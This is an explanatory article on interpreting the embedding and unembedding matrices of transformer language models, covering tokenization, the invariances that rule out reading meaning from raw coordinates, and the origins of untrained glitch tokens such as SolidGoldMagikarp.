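# Interpreting the embedding and unembedding matrices of transformer language models

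## What the embedding and unembedding matrices do

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, word pieces, single bytes, and control markers such as the one that opens a turn in a chat. The model computes with vectors, which are lists of d numbers, with the same d throughout a given model. It uses the embedding matrix, W_E, to turn tokens into vectors, and the unembedding matrix, W_U, to turn a vector into scores for tokens. Both matrices have one row of d numbers for each of the V tokens in the model's vocabulary, though many papers transpose W_U so that each token has a column instead. In the files of open models, the two are usually named embed_tokens and lm_head.

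Both tables start as random numbers, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network so that the model assigns a higher probability to the next token in the training text. Engineers don't choose these values, so the only way to find out what the row for "cat" holds is to examine the trained table.

### From text to token IDs

A tokenizer is a program, separate from the network, that cuts text into tokens. Developers fix its vocabulary before they train the network. The standard method in current models is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a way of compressing data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it so that a translation system with a limited vocabulary could handle words absent from its training text.

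Their procedure starts from single characters. It counts every adjacent pair of symbols in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, replaces that pair everywhere, and counts again. Each round adds one symbol to the vocabulary and one rule to an ordered list of merges. The process stops after a preset number of merges. The paper's toy example uses the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", each with a marker at its end. The first four merges produce "r" plus the marker, then "lo", then "low", then "er" plus the marker. These bring the vocabulary from eleven symbols (ten letters and the marker) to fifteen. The word "lower" isn't in the text, but the merges can still encode it as "low" followed by "er" plus the marker.

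As *LLBPE* (Kovilur, Shekar and Azad, 2026) describes, a tokenizer encodes new text by splitting it into its smallest symbols and then applying the learned merges. It always applies the earliest rule on the list that fits, and stops when none fits. Modern tokenizers use the 256 possible byte values as their smallest symbols instead of characters, so they can encode any string in any script. They also split the text at spaces and punctuation before merging. Kovilur and colleagues point out that without this step, "sample word" could yield a token such as "lewo".

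Tokenizers in the style of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, usually attach a space to the word that follows it, and they distinguish capitals. "cat", "Cat" and "cat" with a leading space can therefore be three tokens with three rows, so a dictionary word has no single vector. The vocabulary also favours strings that were common in the text used to learn its merges. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, ran public web text through the tokenizer of Qwen3.8, a recent family of open models. Tokens for leftover bytes, from characters with no token of their own, made up 0.003% of the tokens in Russian and 45% in Amharic, where most words have no row of their own.

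Each token has a token ID, a whole number that gives its place in the vocabulary. *Supernova* (2025), a paper on a small transformer, describes a byte-level tokenizer that first assigns IDs to the 256 bytes, then adds one token with a new ID for each merge. The network receives a token's ID rather than its letters, and uses the ID to look up the token's vector in the embedding matrix.

### From an ID to a probability

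A token's ID selects a row of W_E. Token 1,000 gets the row with index 1,000, and the model starts from that vector at the token's position in the text. Older models added a second vector to this row to encode the position. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, notes that modern models typically add position information later, inside the attention mechanism. In those models, the row enters the network unaltered.

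The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update of d numbers and adds it. If h₀ is the row from W_E, then after layer ℓ

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update.

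Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the final normalization brings the vector to a standard size. The common form, root mean square normalization, divides each of the vector's d numbers by the square root of the average of their squares, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. Because these scales are fixed after training, an analyst can multiply them into the columns of W_U and treat the two as one matrix.

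W_U now supplies the scores. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row with the normalized vector. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, and it grows both with the lengths of the vectors and with how closely they point the same way. Some models also add a constant to each logit. Finally, softmax turns the V logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

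probability of token j = exp(logit of j) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens.

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the final stage as softmax(W_U LN(h_L)), where LN is the normalization and h_L is the vector after the last of L layers.

This example uses a model small enough to compute by hand, with a vocabulary of five tokens, two dimensions and two layers. The numbers below are invented, and the input is the single token "cat".

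| ID | Token | Row of W_E | Row of W_U | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the | (0, −1) | (1, −1) | −1.2 | 0.30 | 1.3% |
| 1 | cat | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | −1.0 | 0.37 | 1.6% |
| 2 | dog | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 1.22 | 5.2% |
| 3 | sat | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | 2.8 | 16.44 | 70.6% |
| 4 | ran | (−1, 2) | (1, 1) | 1.6 | 4.95 | 21.3% |

The token "cat" has ID 1, which selects the row (2, 1) of the embedding matrix. Suppose the two blocks of the first layer together add (1, 2), giving (3, 3), and those of the second add (−2, 4), giving (1, 7). The root mean square of 1 and 7 is 5, so normalization (with the learned scale set to 1) gives (0.2, 1.4). The logit of "sat" is 0 × 0.2 + 2 × 1.4 = 2.8, and that of "ran" is 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.4 = 1.6. The exponential of the "sat" logit is about 16.44, and the exponentials of all five logits add up to about 23.29, so "sat" has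 a probability of 16.44 / 23.29, or about 70.6%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to all five would leave them unchanged. The logit of "sat" is 1.2 higher than that of "ran", which makes "sat" e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as probable.

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It compares only their directions and ranges from −1 to 1. In the table's W_E, it is 0.89 for "cat" and "dog" and 0 for "cat" and "ran", whose rows are perpendicular. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its rows span. It cannot exceed the number of columns, so the table's W_U has rank 2 even though it has five rows. In a real model V is far larger than d, so the logits of a couple of hundred thousand tokens all depend on a few thousand numbers and cannot all vary independently.

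Vectors from the middle of the network have the same dimension, d, as the final vector, so researchers can apply the final normalization and W_U to them too. They often do this to get a provisional prediction, a technique called the logit lens.

### Tied and untied models

In the toy model, "cat" has the row (2, 1) in W_E and (2, −1) in W_U. A model that learns the two matrices separately is untied. A tied model uses the same matrix for W_E and W_U, so the row for "cat" is both the vector the model starts from when it reads "cat" and the vector it uses to score "cat" as a prediction.

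Tying saves parameters, the individual numbers that training adjusts, and it saves the largest share in small models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, calculate that the two matrices hold over 73% of all parameters in Pythia 70M but only about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version. Developers therefore tend to tie the matrices only in smaller models. In the Qwen3 family, the versions with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters are tied, and those with 8 billion or more are not. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the smaller models that tie, and DeepSeek-V3 among the large ones that do not. But Pythia and OLMo 2 are untied at every size. Tying also affects what the matrix learns, so anyone interpreting the weights has to check first whether the model is tied.

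Two current open models, both untied, show how large these matrices are. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and a residual stream of 2,880 dimensions for GPT-OSS-120B, which makes 579 million parameters per matrix. The card lists 1.16 billion parameters for the two matrices together, out of 116.8 billion in the whole model. For Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen's model card lists 248,320 rows and a dimension of 5,120, or 1.27 billion parameters per matrix. A few hundred of those rows are padding that no token uses and training never reaches.

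A model uses one row of the embedding matrix W_E to look up an input token, but every row of the unembedding matrix W_U to score the candidates for the next token. OpenAI counts the unembedding parameters among those active for each token and leaves out the embedding parameters.

### Why read these matrices, and what stands in the way

Each row of W_E or W_U belongs to a token whose text is in the tokenizer's vocabulary file. If a group of rows turns out to be close together or to have unusually small norms, a researcher can list the tokens and see at once what they have in common. Most of a network's weights have no such labels. To interpret a weight in the middle of a feed-forward block, a researcher has to work out what the internal unit it belongs to responds to, usually by running a lot of text through the model.

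The weights also stay the same for every input, whereas an analysis of the vectors a model computes for one sentence may not apply to another. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares the two approaches on the prompt "The team completed all". The graph of influences computed from the prompt contains links specific to those words, but two of its strong links also appear in a graph computed from weights alone. A single prompt is weak evidence that strong weight connections hold in general. No experiment is needed to show that W_E and W_U stay the same across inputs, since the model looks up the same row for "cat" in every text that contains the token.

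Reading these matrices also takes few computing resources. For the open model MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, Zhang, Tong and colleagues downloaded only the two matrices, which total 4.9 gigabytes, and did not run the model.

The layers between the two matrices make it difficult to predict a model's output from the matrices alone. In GPT-OSS-120B, 36 layers with two blocks each add 72 updates to the row from W_E. Without its two layers, the toy model would send the vector (2, 1) straight to the final normalization. The probability of "sat" would drop from 70.6% to 15.9%, and "cat" and "ran" would tie for first place at 29.9% each, so someone who had only the two matrices would predict the wrong word.

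Layers can ignore part of a row of W_E or remove it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observe that whatever a component adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later component deletes it. They report hints that some components do this. Certain feed-forward units have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they may subtract what they detect, and certain attention heads may cancel information at the position they are working on. The paper presents deletion as a possibility, and it may happen only in some contexts. Because later layers may delete information, a clear pattern in W_E shows only that the information is available at the start. To show that the model uses it, a researcher has to follow it into the layers, or change it and measure the effect on the output.

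W_U has the same problem at the model's output. Its row for "sat" determines which final vectors would give "sat" a high score, but other weights determine whether the layers ever produce such a vector, and for which texts.

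## Why row order and coordinate axes carry little meaning

Many different sets of weights give exactly the same probabilities for every text. A pattern in W_E or W_U that appears in only some of these sets can't explain anything the model does. We can test a pattern by changing the matrices in a way that leaves the output the same and checking whether the pattern is still there. Three such changes rule out much of what a plot of the raw matrices seems to show.

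### Renumbering the vocabulary

Suppose someone swaps the IDs of "cat" and "sat" in the five-token toy model. The tokenizer then turns "cat" into 3, and rows 1 and 3 swap places in both matrices. The input "cat" still selects the row (2, 1), the layers still output (1, 7), and "sat" still has a probability of 70.6%. Only its position in the list of outputs has changed. The same holds for all 120 ways of numbering five tokens, as long as the tokenizer and both matrices use the same numbering.

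Renumbering the tokens before training makes no systematic difference either, because every row is initialized from the same random distribution and the network uses an ID only to select a row. If the matrix shows a drift or a wave from top to bottom, the cause is how the tokenizer assigned the IDs.

### Rotating the residual stream

A rotation turns every vector about the origin and preserves all lengths and angles. It can be written as an orthogonal matrix Q, whose transpose Qᵀ undoes it. Reflections are also orthogonal and work equally well here. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that a transformer can work in rotated coordinates and give the same output.

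The construction first multiplies each row of W_E by Q, so that the residual stream starts in the new coordinates. It also multiplies the output of every attention and feed-forward block by Q, so that each update is in the same coordinates. Normalization then gives the rotated version of its original output, because the root mean square of a vector depends only on its length. Building Qᵀ into every weight matrix that takes its input from the residual stream restores the original coordinates inside each block. Finally, the construction multiplies the rows of W_U by Q. Each logit is then the dot product of a rotated row and a rotated vector, so it is unchanged, because rotation preserves dot products.

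Rotating the toy model by 45 degrees moves its normalized final vector from (0.2, 1.4) to about (−0.85, 1.13), and the W_U row of "sat" from (0, 2) to about (−1.41, 1.41). The logit of "sat" is still 2.8. The W_E row of "dog" moves from (2, 0) to about (1.41, 1.41), so it has one nonzero coordinate before the rotation and two equal ones after it, although the two models behave identically.

The proof requires a normalization that treats all coordinates alike. But the learned scales, or gains, usually differ between coordinates, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that scaling and then rotating differs from rotating and then scaling unless all the gains are equal. For example, with gains of 2 and 1 and a 90-degree counterclockwise rotation, scaling first sends (1, 0) to (2, 0) and then to (0, 2), whereas rotating first sends it to (0, 1), which scaling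 leaves unchanged because the second gain is 1.

The remedy is to fold the gains into the matrix that follows them, for example by folding the final normalization's gains into W_U. Folding leaves every logit the same but changes the lengths of W_U's rows and the angles between them, so an analyst should measure both on the folded matrix. In a tied model, folding makes the unembedding matrix differ from the embedding matrix.

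GPT-2 and other older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts from each vector the average of its own d numbers. Ashkboos and colleagues fold this step in too, by subtracting the average from each row of W_E and from the output of each block in advance. The gain can't be folded in models that normalize a block's output just before adding it to the residual stream, because no weight matrix comes between the gain and the sum to absorb it. The *Atlas* shows that rotating such a model changes its function.

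*ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, stresses that rotating the residual stream's coordinates preserves the model's behavior only if the same rotation is applied to the embeddings, every layer and the unembedding. Rotating W_E alone would break the model. An analyst can compare W_E with W_U within one model because both use the coordinates of the same residual stream. But coordinate 5 of one model has no particular relation to coordinate 5 of a separately trained one.

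Engineers use this freedom to compress models. SliceGPT rotates the vectors so that some coordinates vary little, then deletes those coordinates. It removes up to 25% of Llama-2 70B's parameters while keeping 99% of the model's accuracy on tasks prompted without examples. QuaRot (2024) uses rotations to remove extreme values so that a model can run on 4-bit numbers.

### Adding one vector to every row of W_U

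An unembedding matrix with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) maps a final vector of (2, 1) to the logits 2, 1 and −2, which softmax turns into probabilities of 72.1%, 26.5% and 1.3%. Adding (3, 3) to each row changes the rows to (4, 3), (3, 4) and (2, 3), and the logits to 11, 10 and 7. Each logit rises by 9, the dot product of (3, 3) and (2, 1), so the differences between the logits, and therefore the probabilities, stay the same.

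In general, if u_j is the row of token j, c the added vector and x the final vector, then

(u_j + c) · x = u_j · x + c · x,

and c · x is the same for every token. This works for any c and any x, provided that softmax receives the logits directly. A model that first squeezes its logits through a nonlinear cap would lose the invariance.

The shift does change the rows' lengths and cosine similarities. The first and third rows had length 1 and pointed in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −1. After the shift, their lengths are 5 and 3.6 and their cosine similarity is 0.94. Neither set of numbers describes the model's behaviour better, so analysts need a convention. The usual one, called centering, subtracts the average row from every row. Here, both versions of the matrix become (1, −⅓), (0, ⅔) and (−1, −⅓), because centering removes any vector that was added to every row.

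W_E has no such invariance, because a vector added to all its rows enters the residual stream and reaches the layers. In a tied model, an analyst should therefore center a copy of the matrix to study the output and leave the input matrix unchanged. The average row is also worth studying.

| Change | What it alters | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Renumbering the tokens | Which rows are neighbours | The numbers in each token's row |
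| Rotating the residual stream | Every single coordinate | Row norms, dot products, cosine similarities, singular values |
| Adding a vector to all rows of W_U | Norms, dot products, cosine similarities, singular values | Differences between rows, and so the distances between them |

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, show that changing the weights in ways that don't affect the model's output can still greatly change a measurement. They scored how strongly each attention head in GPT-2 small feeds into later heads, first on the original weights and then after folding in the gains and subtracting the averages. With a score from 2021, only 16 of the 60 strongest connections (20 of each of three kinds) were still on the list after these changes. With the score they propose, which compares directions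 and ignores sizes, 57 of the 60 remained.

The version an analyst has may depend on the software. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, folded the gains and centered W_U by default when loading a model. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that version 3, from April 2026, introduced a loader that keeps the original weights, and that the old loader was removed in September.

### What the stripes in a heatmap are

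A heatmap, which draws each number in a matrix as a coloured cell, is a natural but poor first plot of W_E or W_U. GPT-2 small's W_E has 50,257 rows, so in an image 1,000 pixels high, each line of pixels represents about 50 tokens that are grouped only because their IDs are consecutive.

The most visible feature in a plot of the matrix is usually a set of stripes, which are vertical when each row is a token. Each stripe is a coordinate whose value is large, or small, for most tokens, so the average row has an unusual value there. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's row, and most of the stripes in its W_E are in coordinates where the position vectors also vary a lot.

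Renumbering the tokens doesn't affect stripes, since every token shares them. In W_U, the constant part of each stripe has no effect on the probabilities, so centering can remove it. In W_E, the average row reaches the layers, and its length and its relation to the other weights can affect the model's output. But once the gains are folded in, it doesn't matter that the average row is concentrated in a few columns, because a rotation can spread the same vector over all d coordinates until no stripe is visible.

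### Why some coordinates still stand out

Large models have coordinates in the residual stream with values up to 20 times those of any other, although we would expect no coordinate to stand out after training if the axes were arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause using a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached absolute values above 6, their threshold for an outlier.

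They also measured kurtosis, which needs no threshold. Kurtosis describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. If a model stores its information along random directions, the coordinates of a vector should look like draws from a normal distribution. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same vectors, so the heavy tails were specific to the original axes.

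Two possible causes of the outlier coordinates were LayerNorm, which treats coordinates individually, and rounding errors in computer arithmetic. Elhage and colleagues trained a model whose normalization used a single scale for all coordinates, and its activations had, if anything, heavier tails. When they rotated the trained model's weights, its loss of about 3.02 rose by less than the loss differs between training runs with different random starts, which confirms the rotation invariance in practice. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. These models learned as well as the normal model, although their residual streams had no outlier coordinates.

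That left Adam, the optimizer that adjusts the weights during training. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so its step is the same however the axes are rotated. Adam rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's own gradients. Its first step has the same size in every coordinate, whatever the gradient. For a gradient of (10, 0.1), that step points along (1, 1). If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes about (7.0, 7.1). The step again has two equal parts, but it now points along (1, 0) in the original axes. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes.

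Elhage and colleagues suspected by elimination that Adam causes the outlier coordinates, but said they had not proved it. Caples and Neuhaus tested this in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, though the gradient descent run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The result comes from one small model, but it isolates the effect of the optimizer and agrees with the larger experiments. An outlier coordinate is thus a real effect of training, but a rotated model without it would predict the same words.

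### How much a token ID reveals

Token IDs partly reflect how common tokens are, although the network has no access to the IDs' numerical order. Byte-pair encoding merges the most frequent pairs first, so common strings tend to get low IDs. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared GPT-2's IDs with token counts in 9.04 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.725, so tokens with higher IDs tended to be rarer, with many exceptions.

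Some exceptions come from how the vocabulary is built. GPT-2's lowest 256 IDs belong to the single bytes, which include control characters that hardly ever occur in text, such as IDs 188 to 196. A string can also be frequent when it is merged but rare as a token afterwards. Token 17,629 is " practition", which presumably almost always ends up inside the longer token " practitioner". Special tokens form their own blocks, often after the last merge. GPT-2's end-of-text marker has the last ID, 50,256.

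Tokens with neighbouring IDs can also come from the same source. Between 39,749 and 39,757, GPT-2 has "DeliveryDate", "quickShip", "quickShipAvailable", "isSpecialOrderable", "inventoryQuantity" and "channelAvailability", which look like field names from a shop's web pages. Strings that occur together, and about equally often, are merged into tokens at about the same time, so they get nearby IDs. If the rows of these tokens are similar, it is because of their common origin, and renumbering the tokens would not change the similarity.

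Ndubuaku and Talhi (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Transformer Embedding*, tried to use the order of the IDs directly. Their model has no embedding table. It rescales the ID p to a number between −1 and 1,

x = 2p / (V − 1) − 1,

and computes the sine and cosine of πx, 2πx, 3πx and so on until it has d numbers. A small trained network then adds a correction. With their vocabulary of 30,522 tokens and 512 dimensions, even the fastest wave advances by only 3 degrees from one ID to the next, so neighbouring tokens start out almost identical and the correction has to separate them. The first and last IDs get exactly the same vector, because every wave completes a whole number of cycles over the range.

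The design worked fairly well on a small scale. Ndubuaku and Talhi trained models of one or two layers to compare sentences, and tested them on a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Across four model sizes, the rank correlation with the human ratings (times 100) was 0.1 to 2.3 points lower than with a learned table. The smallest model scored 74.9 with 1.1 million parameters, compared with 77.0 with 8.9 million parameters when it used a learned table. The largest scored 77.4 with 8.9 million parameters, compared with 77.5 with 24.3 million.

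This doesn't establish that the order of the IDs helped. The paper's argument relies on byte-pair encoding, but the experiments used the tokenizer of BERT, an older Google model, which builds its vocabulary by a different method. Ndubuaku and Talhi also don't report a run with shuffled IDs. If such a run had scored as well, the performance would have come from the correction network, and the IDs would have served only to tell tokens apart.

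Bochkov's experiments come closer to that control. In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (Bochkov, 2026), each token's input vector is its ID written as 16 binary digits, repeated to fill the residual stream, and training never changes it. A second version scrambles the code by combining several old digits into each new one, so every token keeps a unique code but shares digits with different tokens than before. A larger follow-up, *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (Bochkov, 2026), repeats the comparison in models of about 1.7 billion parameters. HellaSwag and PIQA are multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

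| Input vectors | Perplexity, small models (lower is better) | HellaSwag | PIQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 2.44 | 57.8% | 72.7% | 47.7% |
| Binary digits of the ID | 2.36 | 52.4% | 70.5% | 42.8% |
| Scrambled digits | 2.39 | 51.4% | 71.2% | 42.3% |

In the small models, the differences between designs were no larger than those between repeated runs of one design, and the scrambled version saw about 5% less text. In the large models, a learned table scored about five points higher on two of the tests. Scrambling lowered scores on those two tests by a point or less and raised the PIQA score slightly. Rescaling the plain codes to a uniform length had a larger effect on LAMBADA, raising the score by 1.8 points. There is little sign that ID order helps, though a small benefit remains possible because the comparison used only one large run per design and one scrambling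 rule.

The fixed codes also show that W_E needs to contain very little information. In these models, rows that share many digits are close together whether or not their tokens have anything in common, but the layers still learn to predict text.

### How to plot the rows

Some groups of tokens, such as numbers and months, have a natural order based on their meaning. For other tokens, an analyst has to choose an order or use a method that doesn't depend on one. The following procedure accounts for all three invariances.

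1. Fold the normalization gains into the weights and center a copy of W_U. Otherwise, norms and angles partly reflect arbitrary choices.
2. Sort the rows by a property of the tokens, such as frequency, script, or type (byte, special token, word with a leading space). Real counts are better than IDs where the training data are public. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counted every token in the roughly 300 billion that make up the training corpus of the Pythia models, and found that 50,063 of the 50,277 entries in the vocabulary occur at all.
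3. Use summaries that don't depend on row order. A histogram of row norms is one, and the singular values from SVD are another. A similarity matrix, which holds the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens, is independent of the coordinate axes, though its own rows still need an order. For all of GPT-2's vocabulary it would have 2.5 billion entries, so a sample or a chosen group of tokens is more practical.
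4. Cluster the rows before drawing a heatmap, so that similar tokens are next to each other. Clustering algorithms also find blocks in noise. To check for this, shuffle the values within each column separately, which destroys any real similarity between rows, and cluster again.
5. If a pattern depends on row order, shuffle the rows and make the same plot or calculation many times. A real effect of order should be rare among the shuffled versions.

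The toy W_E is small enough to run the last step in full, over all 120 possible row orders. In the actual order, "cat" is next to "dog" and "sat" is next to "ran", and the average cosine similarity of adjacent rows is 0.17. The average over all pairs, which is also the expected score of a random order, is −0.17. But 18 of the 120 orders score at least 0.17, so a random order would score this high 15% of the time. The score is therefore weak evidence that the order means anything.

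In a real vocabulary, shuffling all the rows is often too weak a test. Token IDs track frequency, so any other property that varies with frequency will also show a trend down the matrix, and shuffling will remove it. A stricter test groups tokens of similar frequency and shuffles only within each group, keeping bytes and special tokens separate. If the pattern remains just as strong, frequency and token type are enough to explain it.

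## Special, unused and under-trained tokens

Some rows of W_E and W_U belong to tokens that rarely or never appeared in the training text. These rows mostly reflect random initialization and side effects of training, and a few hundred of them can distort statistics for the whole vocabulary. An analyst should separate them from the ordinary tokens before measuring anything else.

### The classes of token

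Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for such tokens in 24 open models. Most of the examples below come from their paper, *Fishing for Magikarp*.

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trained control token | Marks structure and occurs in training | GPT-2's end-of-text marker |
| Reserved token | Has an entry in the tokenizer but no use yet | 1,542 untrained special tokens in Jamba v0.1 |
| Padding row | Rounds up the size of the matrix | The last 411 rows of Pythia 12B |
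| Impossible byte | A byte that valid text never contains | 0xFF |
| Unreachable token | Has a text, but the tokenizer never produces it from that text | Over 1,400 emoji tokens in Command R |
| Under-trained token | Looks ordinary, but training text hardly contains it | " TheNitrome" in GPT-2 |

The number of padding rows is the number of rows in the matrix minus the number of entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, give 50,688 rows for Pythia 12B, whose tokenizer has 50,277 entries. Developers round up the number of rows because chips handle some matrix sizes more efficiently.

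UTF-8, the standard way to store text as bytes, uses only 243 of the 256 byte values. The other 13 are the impossible bytes, which are 0xC0, 0xC1 and 0xF5 to 0xFF in hexadecimal. The first two could only begin a two-byte version of a character that already has a one-byte form, which the standard forbids. The rest would begin characters beyond the end of the Unicode range, or sequences longer than four bytes. Many tokenizers have tokens for all 256 values anyway. A few other bytes are legal but almost never occur. For example, 0xF1 begins only characters that Unicode has not assigned yet. Tokens that hold part of a character, such as two of the three bytes of a Chinese character, can't be displayed alone but may be common in training.

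Land and Bartolo find unreachable tokens by converting each token ID to text and tokenizing that text again. A token is unreachable if this does not return its original ID. The usual causes are configuration errors and conflicts between learned tokens and tokens that developers added by hand. For example, the tokenizers of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma have one token for the letter "A" and another for the byte that encodes it, and never produce the second. But an unreachable token may still have a trained row. OLMo's tokenizer has over 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks, many of which occur in the training data. Land and Bartolo trace the mismatch partly to a change in the tokenizer software.

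A token can also belong to different classes in the two matrices. A start-of-text marker begins every training text, so its W_E row is well trained. But its W_U row is like that of an unused token, because the marker is never the correct next token. Land and Bartolo found this pattern in Jamba, which gave its start marker a probability of at most about 10⁻⁸ in their tests.

Whether a chat marker is trained can depend on the version of the model. If the marker first occurs in chat fine-tuning, its rows are untrained in the pretrained version and trained in the chat version. Developers often compute the loss only on the chatbot's replies. In that case, the marker that opens the user's turn gets a trained W_E row, but its W_U row receives only the updates given to incorrect next tokens. The tokenizer alone doesn't show when training began to use a marker. For example, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*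 model card, all stages of training used one tokenizer that already included the chat-format tokens.

Land and Bartolo also found that many tokens they expected to be untrained, such as the mask marker, which these models have no use for, had been in the training data. They probably came from code and tutorials that mention the markers by name, which tokenizers then converted into the real control tokens.

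### Why untrained rows look as they do

The loss depends on a row of W_E only at the positions where the model reads that token. If a batch of training text doesn't contain the token, its row gets a gradient of zero. What happens next depends on weight decay, a rule that shrinks weights by a small fraction at every step. If training applies it to the whole matrix with learning rate η and decay strength λ, a row that never gets a gradient has this value after T steps:

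e_T = (1 − ηλ)^T e₀,

where e₀ is its random starting value. With η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and 100,000 steps, the row shrinks to about 5% of its original length and keeps its random direction. Without weight decay, it stays exactly where it started.

Land and Bartolo found that the rows of W_E for untrained tokens are close to zero in OLMo v1.7, which was trained with weight decay on W_E, but not in OLMo v1, which was trained without it. Pythia's training software applies the decay only to rows that the current batch uses, so Pythia's untrained rows are short but not close to zero.

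The rows of W_U behave differently because every token takes part in every prediction. Let x be the final vector at one position after normalization, u_j the W_U row of token j, p_j the probability of that token, and y the correct next token. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token:

L = −log p_y = −u_y · x + log Σ_k exp(u_k · x).

The derivative of the second term with respect to u_j is x times exp(u_j · x) / Σ_k exp(u_k · x), which is p_j x. The first term contributes −x if j is the correct token and nothing otherwise. Together,

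∂L/∂u_j = (p_j − 1[j = y]) x,

where 1[j = y] is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of this from the row. It therefore moves the correct token's row towards x and every other row away from x, in proportion to the probability that the model gave that token.

In the toy model from the first section, the final vector is (0.2, 1.4). If "sat" is the correct next token, the gradient for its row is (0.706 − 1) × (0.2, 1.4), or about (−0.06, −0.41), and the row moves towards the final vector. The gradient for the row of "ran" is 0.213 × (0.2, 1.4), or about (0.04, 0.30), so that row moves away. The token "the" has a probability of 1.3%, so its row moves in the same direction as the row of "ran" but about a sixteenth as far.

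A token that never occurs in the training text is never the correct answer. Over a batch of N positions, its average gradient is

(1/N) Σ_t p_j(t) x_t,

a weighted sum of the final vectors in which no weight is negative. Early in training, the model gives all tokens a probability of about 1/V, so the rows of all unseen tokens get almost the same update, directed away from the average final vector. These updates accumulate if the final vectors have a direction in common. For example, two unseen rows that start at (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) have a cosine similarity of −1. After both have moved by (0, −1), it is 0.98. Weight decay makes them still more alike by shrinking their random starting values.

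The gradient on an unseen token's unembedding row shrinks as the token's predicted probability falls. Plain gradient descent would then barely change the row, but Adam rescales small gradients and can keep changing it. Land and Bartolo offer the working hypothesis that the model learns a constant component in the residual stream that, combined with the shared direction of these rows, gives all unseen tokens very negative logits.

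In a tied model, the single matrix receives both input and output gradients. An unseen token's row still gets output updates at every step, so it won't simply shrink to zero. Its direction is therefore a better clue than its length to whether the token was trained.

There is no sharp boundary between untrained and well-trained rows. Papadimitriou and Prince tracked W_E through 153 checkpoints of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. The rows for the most frequent words lost all trace of their random initial values, while the rows for rarer words kept some.

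### SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) came across these rows by accident in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, while grouping GPT tokens with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into clusters around central points. To label each cluster, they looked up the token nearest to its center. The same odd strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", though they rarely belonged to the cluster being labeled. Many of these tokens were among the closest to the average of all the rows; they did not have the smallest norms, as Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed.

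In GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer, the embedding row for " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from the average row, while the mean distance for the vocabulary is 1.00. Another 27 tokens have distances between 0.061 and 0.065. Thirteen of the 28 are unprintable and have the IDs 124, 125 and 177 to 187, which GPT-2's tokenizer assigns to the 13 bytes that cannot occur in valid UTF-8. Since GPT-J is untied, weight decay would produce these similar distances, because rows that have shrunk almost to zero are all about as far from the average row as the origin is.

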